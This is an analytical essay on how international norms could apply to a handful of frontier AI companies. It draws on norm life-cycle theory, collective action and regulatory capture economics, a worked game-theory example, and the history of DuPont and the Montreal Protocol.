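# A handful of frontier AI companies as the targets of international norms

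## Norms, companies and governments

An international norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, whether or not it is law. Most of the norms that scholars of international relations have studied apply to states: governments should not use chemical weapons, should let women vote and should spare army medics. Artificial intelligence fits this pattern badly because a few private companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train the most capable systems and decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. These frontier companies, defined as those that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, cannot sign treaties.

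Most of the governments that can sign international agreements on AI have no frontier company on their territory, and those with the most to give up have often been the least willing to sign. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman 2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI, describes this pattern in the long United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where the states more able to deploy such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. The pattern is less clear for AI in general. The essay cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none. The G7 includes the United States, which has the most frontier companies, but not China, and nearly everything that states have agreed on AI at the global level is non-binding.

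A norm for a handful of companies might be easier to establish because so few have to agree. It might also depend on those companies' commercial strategy and on the governments that have power over them. Judging between these possibilities requires some account of how norms spread.

### The norm life cycle

The standard account is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). It draws mainly on the history of women's suffrage and the laws of war, and describes a three-stage life cycle in which a norm emerges, spreads rapidly and is finally taken for granted. Different actors and motives drive each stage, and many norms never get past the first.

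Norms emerge through the work of norm entrepreneurs, the people, states, companies or groups that campaign for others to adopt them. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and promoted its cause through the first Geneva Convention. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. This was typical because a new norm always competes with an older idea of what is proper. Its promoters try to persuade others, and they rename and dramatise a practice until it looks wrong. They need an organisation to work from, and they usually need states to take up the cause. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain the motives of such people without empathy, altruism or sincere belief. Companies fit this description awkwardly because they may also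 have commercial motives. Microsoft, for example, was defending a principle when it campaigned for rules on state cyberattacks, but it also had customers to protect.

If the entrepreneurs persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and then spreads quickly, in what Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm cascade. Women's suffrage is a clear example. After the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, and before that year no state did so without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including states with no such pressure at home.

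During a cascade, states that have adopted the norm press others to adopt it, using diplomatic praise and censure and sometimes material sanctions or rewards. Governments give way because they want to look legitimate abroad, which matters partly because their own citizens compare them with other governments. They also want to belong among their peers, and their leaders want to think well of themselves.

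In the last stage of the cycle, compliance becomes almost automatic and debate stops. This happens largely through habit and professional training, which teaches doctors, soldiers and lawyers their profession's values along with its techniques.

Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the existence of a norm from obedience to it. Their evidence for a norm is the justifications it prompts. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep land mines in South Korea, the explanation was a sign that a norm against mines was forming, because without one the United States would have had nothing to explain. The same test can apply to a company, since a developer that publishes its reasons for skipping a safety test acknowledges the standard it is breaking.

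### Counting adopters

Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at roughly a third of all states. Twenty states were about a third of the total in 1930. In the campaign against anti-personnel land mines, support reached sixty states, again about a third, by May 1997, and 124 states accepted the Ottawa treaty banning the mines that December. The fraction comes from a small number of cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink offer it as a tentative hypothesis. They concede that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will.

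They add that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain, which both produced land mines, were critical to the ban, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. Their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty may well have helped set off the cascade. Moral stature can also make a state critical, as it did South Africa under Nelson Mandela. The idea also applies to firms, so a critical adopter can be a state or a company.

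Whether a frontier AI norm has reached its tipping point can depend on whether one counts all the states that endorse it or only the critical adopters. The United Nations has 193 members, a third of which is about 65. Suppose 150 of them endorsed a norm that developers must let outsiders test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. That would be more than twice the number needed under the one-third rule. But if the United States, China and the companies in those two countries stood aside, the endorsements alone would not subject any frontier model to testing.

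The norm against land mines cascaded even though the United States refused to join the ban, and it still did some good because every army that gave up mines laid fewer of them. A state without a frontier AI developer can't contribute directly in this way by adopting a norm, but it can add pressure. The theory offers less support here, since Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about standards for states and explained compliance by what states and their leaders want. A company answers to customers, investors, staff and regulators, and it is not obvious that the disapproval of 150 foreign ministries would influence any of them. Finnemore and Sikkink do note, in a footnote, that environmental activists had sometimes bypassed governments and lobbied polluting corporations directly, as in the campaign against McDonald's clamshell packaging, but they treat this as an exception to the central place of states.

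A state may also sign up to a norm for the sake of its reputation, or for a seat in the discussion, without changing its conduct. Sweijs and Romansky (2024) call this "norm signalling" in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*. They argue that a norm is more likely to take hold if key actors can accept it given their interests and values, others can verify compliance, and someone can enforce it. Verification looks especially hard for frontier AI because much of the relevant conduct takes place inside the company before anyone outside sees the product.

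### The frontier companies in late 2026

Only a few companies are critical adopters of norms for frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the five best-resourced frontier developers. All five are American companies or parts of one, although Google DeepMind has its head office in London. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind.

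Ownership of computing power, or compute, is also concentrated, but in a slightly different group of companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google, which owns the most by Epoch AI's estimates, and Meta both train frontier models on their own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent compute. Epoch AI describes them as almost entirely dependent on the large cloud companies, though it also notes reports that both want to invest in their own compute.

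The 71% does not measure control over frontier AI, because the chips also serve cloud customers and the owners' other products. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier development. The ownership data also leave out some of the world's chips. Epoch AI's estimates for individual developers are rougher. It puts OpenAI at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic at probably more than one million at the end of 2025.

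Even with these caveats, the figures are a reason to add cloud providers to the list of critical adopters. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle agreed, for instance, to rent large clusters only to developers who meet some standard, that norm could reach companies that had never agreed to it. Chesterman likewise places the chokepoints of frontier AI in compute, cloud services, model development and deployment, all of which a few firms in a few jurisdictions control.

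### Addressing companies without a treaty

International standards can reach a company through a government's laws or address the company directly. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) do both. John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject, developed them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. Of the thirty-one principles, the first ten concern the duty of states to protect human rights, the next fourteen the responsibility of companies to respect them, and the last seven remedies for victims (Backer 2024).

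The principles give states a *duty* and companies a *responsibility*. The duty rests on human rights law that already binds states, and it requires them to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses by third parties, including businesses. The principles apply to every business enterprise, whatever its size, sector, location or ownership, but they create no new obligations in international law. Companies did not sign the principles, so they cannot avoid them by refusing to sign. The trade-off for this wide coverage is that a company that ignores the principles faces no penalty unless a national law, court, customer or investor imposes one.

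Governments are responsible for much of that work. Under the second principle, states should make clear that they expect companies domiciled in their territory to respect human rights throughout their operations. According to the official commentary, international law generally neither requires states to regulate what their companies do abroad nor forbids them from doing so where there is a recognised basis for jurisdiction. The commentary recommends a mix of voluntary and mandatory measures. A government can require parent companies to report on their worldwide operations, attach conditions to export credit, or use its own purchasing to influence companies. In conflict zones, it should deny public support to a company that is involved in gross abuses and refuses to cooperate.

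States have adopted the same distinction in wording for digital technology. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, Chesterman points out, UN members *committed* themselves to making their legislation on digital technologies comply with international law, including human rights law, but only *called on* technology companies to respect human rights. The Guiding Principles could rely on human rights obligations that states had accepted decades earlier, whereas there is far less law of that kind on how a company should train or test a frontier model.

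### Private authority

Companies set norms as well as being subject to them. Private authority is rule-making by non-state actors that others accept as legitimate and follow, and research on it dates from a time when globalisation seemed to be taking power from governments. In *Private Authority and International Affairs*, Haufler, Porter and Cutler (1999) collected cases in which firms cooperated across borders to set standards for themselves and others. They asked whether such firms were supplying collective goods that governments had failed to supply, or organising to keep governments out of their business. The same question applies to the AI industry's voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that carry no legal penalty in themselves. A single pledge may well serve both purposes.

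Hall and Biersteker, in *The emergence of private authority in the international system*, define authority as legitimised power, which people obey without coercion because they consent to it, out of trust, persuasion or even apathy. They distinguish the market authority of firms and financial institutions, the moral authority of campaign groups and religious movements, and the "illicit" authority of mafias and mercenaries. They add that governments help to create private authority. For example, a finance minister who says that global markets leave no choice of policy gives those markets authority.

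Jessica Green, a political scientist who studies environmental rules, distinguishes two kinds of private authority by their origin. Authority is delegated when states hand a task to a private body. It is entrepreneurial when private actors write rules on their own initiative and persuade others to adopt them, as when a group of charities decides what counts as sustainable fishing. *Rethinking Private Authority* (Green, 2014) found that delegation had played a small but steady part in environmental treaties for fifty years, mostly in carrying them out, while most entrepreneurial environmental rules were less than two decades old.

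Green also argues that authority is a relationship, so a rule-maker has none until somebody decides to follow the rule. By this standard, an AI developer that publishes a policy for handling dangerous models governs only itself. It gains private authority only when competitors, customers or governments adopt the policy as a standard for others. AI companies clearly control what they build, but that control does not make anyone else's conduct proper or improper.

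In *Blurred Lines*, a later study of carbon offsets (the purchase of emission cuts made elsewhere), Green (2016) counted forty-one states whose climate policies allowed offsets, or fourteen if the European Union's twenty-eight members at the time are counted as one. Many of these states recognised private offset standards in voluntary schemes, but only Switzerland, the United States and Canada let companies use them in some capacity to meet a legal requirement. Private rules mostly supplemented public ones, and governments noticed them because of active campaign groups within their borders. If AI follows the same course, governments may readily praise company safety frameworks but write few of them into binding law.

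### States as gatekeepers

In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026), Daugirdas doubts that private actors ever gained as much influence as the earlier literature supposed. Daugirdas accepts that their presence has grown. By one estimate, the share of international organisations giving them some form of access rose from 56% in 1990 to more than 90% two decades later. But Daugirdas argues that states granted this access and can withdraw it. Developing countries led the effort to limit private influence at the World Health Organization after the Gates Foundation had become its second-largest contributor. China's crackdown on digital platforms in 2021 cut the value of its technology companies by about a trillion dollars.

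Accounting standards are a milder example. Professional associations from ten countries set up a private board to write rules for financial reporting, and by 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted them. Their wide adoption drew criticism of the board's makeup, and the board eventually came under a state-controlled monitoring body. This made it a hybrid regime, in which states and private actors jointly make or run the rules.

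For AI, Daugirdas relies on a dispute from early 2026. The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the administration objected to the company's limits on the use of its models. A Pentagon official said that Congress, not Anthropic, makes the rules. The episode is good evidence that a government will seriously harm a leading AI company, but weaker evidence that state control helps to establish a norm of restraint, since the company had set the limits and the government wanted them removed.

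Gatekeepers also differ in the kind of power they have over a frontier company. A company's home state is the state where it has its headquarters and which has the most legal power over it. A market state's main power over a foreign company is control of access to its customers. The United States can change what its developers are allowed to do anywhere, and its controls on chip exports limit what developers elsewhere can train. Its policy can also change after an election. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the trained parameters of certain advanced models, and the next administration, as Chesterman recounts, declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. A market state can set conditions for sale on its own territory, but its leverage depends on how much the company would lose in sales by refusing. If the 150 states in the earlier example included neither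 the United States nor China, access to their customers would be their main source of legal power over the companies.

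## How a small number of firms can help or hinder a norm

Establishing a norm for frontier AI may require persuading only half a dozen companies, and economists have long argued that small groups cooperate more readily than large ones. That argument is weaker when the members compete for the same customers. Companies may also support a rule because it hurts their competitors, so a norm that is easy to establish may do little for its stated purpose.

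### The small-group argument

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) is about collective goods, which every member of a group enjoys once anyone provides them. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe is a collective good for AI companies because it protects even those that spent nothing on safety. Each member would therefore like the others to pay. In a group of thousands, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and Olson concluded that self-interested members will contribute nothing unless someone rewards them for contributing or punishes them for refusing.

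In a small group, each member gets a larger share of the benefit and so has more reason to contribute. Bargaining is also easier because there are fewer parties, and members are more likely to notice when one of them stops contributing. A member thinking of leaving has to consider that its exit would increase the burden on the others, who might then leave too. It could end up worse off than if it had kept contributing.

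Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a collective good to provide it alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether a single member contributes. In an "intermediate" group, members notice each other's contributions, but none gains enough to provide the good alone. The frontier companies probably belong to this third type. In Olson's theory, such a group may or may not provide the good, and it cannot do so without some coordination.

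Mancur Olson's evidence that small groups work better came partly from committees. In one large bank, the subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, while those that did not had 14. This is weak evidence about AI companies, which compete with each other for customers, while members of a bank's committee do not. *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond* (Congleton, 2015) adds that politics, technology and culture also affect which groups manage to organise, so the number of members is not enough to predict whether a group will.

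### Rivals and holdouts

Olson noticed that the same firms can be allies in one setting and rivals in another. An industry lobbying for lower taxes welcomes every firm that will help, and a firm that does not help does not reduce the others' gains. But when the industry tries to raise prices by restricting output, a single firm outside the agreement can expand and take the others' sales. The agreement therefore needs nearly every firm, which gives any holdout (an existing company that stays outside a norm its peers have accepted) what Olson called "extraordinary bargaining power".

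A developer that refuses to take part can undermine some AI norms but does little harm to others. If several developers publish their research on making models safe, they lose little when another developer reads it and publishes nothing. But if they agree to delay the release of powerful models, a developer that does not delay can win their customers. This is a form of leakage, the movement of the restricted activity to companies or places outside the norm. Each large developer therefore has something close to a veto over a norm like this, and could use it to ask for a weaker rule or for a favour from its government, such as a contract or relief from the antitrust laws that limit agreements between competitors.

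A norm can sometimes survive one holdout. Olson allowed that a collusive agreement might survive if the holdout's costs rise steeply as it expands. An AI developer that is short of chips may be in this position, because it could not quickly serve everyone who wanted to switch to it.

One company acting alone seems to achieve much less than a common rule would. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work without making the world safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. If all three race, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two slow down somewhat and the probability falls to 57%. A rule that holds all three to the same low level would reduce it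 to 6%, so the single company achieves about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the probabilities themselves.

Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge by all three to go slowly would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia did reach an agreement in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord avoids this difficulty because the companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits but not to any limit on speed, which is what they compete on.

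### Raising rivals' costs

A company may want a norm because it raises competitors' costs. The classic analysis of this strategy, *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market. The large firm may never recover those losses. Raising rivals' costs, by contrast, can pay immediately, because a rival with higher costs produces less even if it stays in business, and the large firm can then charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the leading firm.

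A large firm gains from a costly rule if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. In an invented example, a testing rule adds $1 to what a large AI developer spends on each customer and $4 to what its small rivals spend. If the rivals cut back and the market price rises by $2, the rivals earn $2 less per customer and the large developer earns $1 more, so it would favour the rule even if the tests found nothing.

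Salop and Scheffman show that the price rises most when customers have few alternatives. If customers can easily do without the product, the price hardly moves and the strategy fails. In AI, a good open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) could keep the price down by giving customers an alternative. Companies that sell access to closed models would therefore have a commercial reason to want a rule that also covers open-weight ones.

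A whole industry can gain in a similar way. If something else keeps new firms out, a rule that raises every existing firm's costs equally may still increase total profits, as long as the price rises by more than average cost. Unanimous support among the leading companies is therefore poor evidence that a rule leaves them worse off.

Much of the cost of complying with an AI safety rule may be fixed, because a developer pays about the same for a set of tests whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs* points out that earlier work dealt mainly with costs that vary with output, and extends the theory to fixed costs. A fixed cost may not change what a small firm charges, but if it is large enough, the firm will leave the market or never enter it.

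### Regulatory capture

Companies can also gain from rules by influencing the governments that make them. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists came to call this regulatory capture, though Stigler's article does not use the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

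Stigler started from the premise that only the state can legally coerce. An industry might use the state's power to obtain subsidies, keep out new firms, suppress substitutes or fix prices. He thought most industries with enough political power would rather have barriers to entry than cash subsidies, because new firms would enter to claim a share of any subsidy. American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year, but he estimated that the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash.

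Voters allow this because each of them loses too little to study the matter, while the industry has much at stake and can offer politicians votes and money. Stigler drew here on the free-rider problem that Olson had analysed. He conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into lobbying because its members can share the cost more easily. If he was right, the concentration that makes an AI norm easier to negotiate also makes it easier for the companies to shape the norm in their favour.

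Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states' weight limits for lorries were stricter where lorries competed more directly with railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a lorry that served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more and could therefore replace the train. His study of occupational licensing was less convincing, and he said the results were not robust. He also recognised that politics limits what the largest firms can get. The smallest oil refiners, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily consumption, against 3.8% for the largest. Small AI developers might likewise win exemptions that the leading companies would not have chosen.

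*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators depend on those companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption. An official who wants to know how to test a frontier model has few people to ask outside the companies that build such models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that when the heads of several AI companies spoke in favour of slower development in September 2026, critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents.

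A rule can protect incumbents and still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Sam Peltzman, an economist who revised Stigler's theory, thinks this is true of some health and safety rules. Large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a medicine works than small ones can, but patients may still be better off with the requirement. A company's commercial motive, such as DuPont's interest in regulating ozone-depleting chemicals, is more useful for predicting which rules it will support than for judging whether those rules do any good.

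### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how holdouts and new entrants affect a pact. There are N identical firms, of which *k* comply with a norm. Compliance costs a firm 10 in each period. Each complier's restraint is worth 3 to every firm, including those that do not comply, and each complier loses 3 in business to each non-complier. A complier therefore gets

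3*k* − 10 − 3(N − *k*).

A firm that doesn't comply pays nothing, gets the same 3*k* from the others' restraint and takes another 3*k* in business from them, for a total of 6*k*. If no firm complies, they all get 0.

| Situation | Each complier gets | Each non-complier gets |
|---|---|---|
| Five firms, all comply | 5 | – |
| Five firms, one holdout | −1 | 24 |
| Five comply, one outsider enters | 2 | 30 |
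| Five comply, two outsiders enter | −1 | 30 |

If one of the five firms holds out, the other four would do better with no pact, so the pact fails (Olson's veto). The pact survives one new entrant, though the compliers' gain falls from 5 to 2, and a second entrant makes it fail. In general, the compliers come out ahead only if they outnumber the non-compliers by at least four.

Even when all five comply, each is tempted to leave. A firm that defects gets 24 in that period instead of 5. Suppose that the others then give up as well, so that everyone gets 0 from then on. The choice is between 24 once and 5 in every period, and it depends on how much the firm cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. A stream of 5 per period is worth 5/(1 − δ), so staying pays if

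5/(1 − δ) ≥ 24, or δ ≥ 19/24, which is about 0.79.

With one entrant outside the pact, a company that complies gets 2 per period, while one that defects still gets 24. The discount factor must then be at least 22/24, or about 0.92. If a period is a year, many established companies would meet the first condition and some would meet the second. A company that expects the next year or two to decide who leads the industry might meet neither.

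Fudenberg and Koh reach a related result in a more careful model, in which two AI firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. If development gets too far ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that ends the profits of both. Where the danger grows as a race goes on, patient firms are more inclined to hold back, because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, and each firm's threat to resume racing if the other does can keep both slow. When it is high, a firm would slow down at least briefly even if its rival kept racing.

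### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that firms always know who is complying. If the others took two periods to notice a defection, the defector would collect 24 twice, and the discount factor would have to be about 0.89 even without an entrant. Fudenberg and Koh find the same effect when companies have internal models that their rivals cannot see. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint may survive a short delay between development and deployment but not a long one, since a company can build a lasting lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could help by revealing progress earlier.

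Real firms are also unequal. If compliance cost one of the five 16 instead of 10, that firm would lose 1 even if all five complied, and the others would have to compensate or exempt it. Some firms may profit from the norm. One that earned an extra 20 by complying, perhaps because it sold a substitute for the restricted product, would comply even if the other four refused.

The model also leaves out governments. A fine of more than 19 on any defector would keep the five-firm pact together no matter how impatient the firms were. But a government could just as easily reward the defector or prohibit the pact.

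The example does not show that fewer firms are better, either. Ten firms that all complied would get 20 each, because every additional firm's restraint is worth another 3 to everyone. The argument for small numbers is that bargaining and monitoring are easier, which the example ignores, and that one of the ten might refuse. Gan's model supports small numbers for another reason. It holds total risk constant as the number of companies grows, provided they all do the same amount of research, so each company in a larger group takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and can take the prize from more rivals. In the model, two companies put 11% of their computing power into research on more capable AI models, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the maximum allowed. If each added company instead brings its own fixed amount of risk, research per company can fall as the number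 grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

### Questions to ask of each case

These mechanisms suggest six questions about any norm that depends on a few companies.

- Who gains from the rule? A company that expects to profit needs little persuasion, but it may also shape the rule to burden its rivals.
- Does a substitute exist for the restricted product or practice? A good one lowers the cost of complying, and whoever sells it has a reason to campaign for the norm.
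- What does the home state want? It can punish defectors, but it can also protect them or forbid the companies to cooperate.
- How fast can outsiders enter? A pact among today's leaders may not last if a new company can catch up within a year.
- Can others see whether a company complies? The longer a breach stays hidden, the more it pays.
- What do outsiders lose? If customers, suppliers or governments refuse to deal with companies outside the norm, a holdout may gain little by refusing to join.

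## The Montreal Protocol and the chemical producers

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, adopted on 16 September 1987, is the best-known international agreement to restrict an industry with only a few large producers. Its main target was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronics. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the American company DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major producers worldwide.

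By 2010 the Montreal Protocol had ended about 95% of CFC use. DuPont opposed most limits for twelve years before it began to support them, and historians disagree about why it changed its position.

### Twelve years of opposition

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift to the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation, so losing it would harm people and the environment.

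DuPont and other chemical companies put $3–5 million into academic research, and DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but also warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans.

Consumers turned against CFC sprays before the government banned them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. This put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. By 1978 the United States had banned CFC aerosols except for essential uses such as inhalers. Gareau (2010) points out in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* that the ban covered only about half of American CFC use. These were the uses where CFCs were cheapest to replace.

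ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments rejected the American approach. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market, which is a clear case of leakage. The American ban also left factories in the US with spare capacity, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade.

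In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses. DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist the plan, which lapsed under the Reagan administration. Gareau reports that DuPont and ICI both stopped their research on substitutes in 1981. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont had spent some $70 million on this research in the second half of the 1970s.

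International talks led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which provided for cooperation on research and monitoring but required no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine was the cause.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to assess how growing CFC production would affect the ozone layer. Almost every scenario they tested produced significant losses, and they concluded that production should not rise above its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September DuPont announced that it would support international limits. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted the idea of a limit but wanted one that left room for growth.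 A year later, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve CFC production, although DuPont still maintained in public that the science justified only a cap.

### What the treaty required

The original text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used mostly in fire extinguishers. Each party had to hold its annual consumption of the CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Production had to fall in the same steps, with a small allowance for supplying developing countries and for moving production between parties. Halon consumption only had to stop growing from 1992. The protocol weighted each chemical by the damage it does to ozone, so a country could meet its CFC limit by cutting whichever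 CFCs were easiest to replace.

The conditions for entry into force reflected the concentration of the market. At least eleven states or regional organisations had to ratify the treaty, and together they had to represent at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Gareau describes this as a share of production, but the original text and UNEP's *Article 16* web page specify consumption. The difference was probably small in practice. CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price, so companies made them near their largest markets.

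This threshold worked differently from Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third of all states. A hundred small countries could have ratified the treaty without bringing it into force, because its terms made the largest consumers critical adopters. The rule also protected countries that ratified early, since they would not have to make cuts until most of the market was covered. The United States ratified in April 1988. Britain and the European Economic Community followed in mid-December, about two weeks before the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

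Consumption also counted in later votes. If the parties could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, as long as that majority accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The new limits bound every party, including any that had voted against them.

The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. They then had to list products that contained the chemicals, and any party that did not object to the list had to ban imports of those products from non-parties too. Parties also had to study whether to restrict goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, which could include circuit boards. From 1993, industrialised countries could no longer subtract CFC exports to non-parties from their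 own consumption, and developing-country parties could not export CFCs to non-parties at all.

A non-party could escape the import bans by showing that it fully complied with the limits. Gareau writes that this exception was meant to prevent complaints under world trade rules, and that many observers regard the trade clause as the treaty's real enforcement power. The clause gave a producer's home state a reason to join, because its companies would otherwise lose foreign customers. It put less pressure on a country with a large domestic market, which could keep making CFCs for its own use.

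The treaty therefore needed developing countries, whose consumption was growing fast enough to undermine it if they refused to join. The 1987 text allowed those that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person a year to delay each step by ten years. It also included a general commitment to help them obtain substitutes, aid and credit, but it did not create a fund. Developing countries argued that they had not caused ozone depletion, since industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs. Neither China nor India appears among the signatures and accessions that the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed in March 1990.

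At a meeting in London in June 1990, the industrialised countries agreed to set up a multilateral fund. They also promised access to technology but rejected compulsory licensing, so DuPont and other companies kept control of their inventions. The later text of the protocol in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) has a separate article on technology transfer. The London amendment entered into force on 10 August 1992, according to a United Nations handbook.

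### From halving to phase-out

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed advised DuPont that restoring the ozone layer would require almost eliminating CFC production. Later that month the company announced it would phase out its CFC production.

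Falkner treats this announcement as the decisive event in the treaty's later development because it split the industry. In December 1988 Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer, accepted an eventual phase-out, and the following April it set itself a deadline of 1995. The German government pressed the European Community for an early phase-out date, and the Community agreed to end CFC production by 2000. A day later, President George H. W. Bush announced the same goal for the United States, provided safe substitutes were available.

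The parties then tightened the treaty three times in five years. Governments were more lenient with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the main early substitutes, which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do. The table gives the dates for industrialised countries.

| Meeting | CFCs | HCFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve by July 1998 | No limit |
| London, 1990 | Phase out by 2000 | Non-binding goal of 2040, or 2020 if possible |
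| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase out by 1996 | Phase out by 2030 |
| Vienna, 1995 | No new date | Phase out by 2020, with ten more years for servicing equipment |

American CFC production had ended by 1996, according to MIT Technology Review (2007). DuPont had planned to stop in 1994, but the US government asked it to continue for another year. American carmakers had been slow to switch away from CFCs, and officials feared that drivers would blame the government for the rising cost of repairing their air conditioners.

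### Why DuPont changed its position

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit. The two most common CFCs earned little by the 1980s, while DuPont expected their substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. The substitutes needed sophisticated engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep out smaller competitors. Customers were unlikely to resist the higher price, because the chemical was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. DuPont planned for HCFCs to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs. Even at five times the old price, meeting 40% of demand would bring in twice the revenue of meeting all of it with CFCs, though the substitutes also cost more to make.

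The prospect of profit does not explain why DuPont waited until 1986. Its scientists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained on sale, so the substitutes could make money only if governments restricted CFCs. Yet DuPont fought the EPA's 1980 proposal, which would have created a market for them in the United States. An international limit had the advantage of also binding DuPont's European competitors, ICI and Atochem. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support for the treaty depended partly on assurances from US officials that it would not give European producers a competitive advantage.

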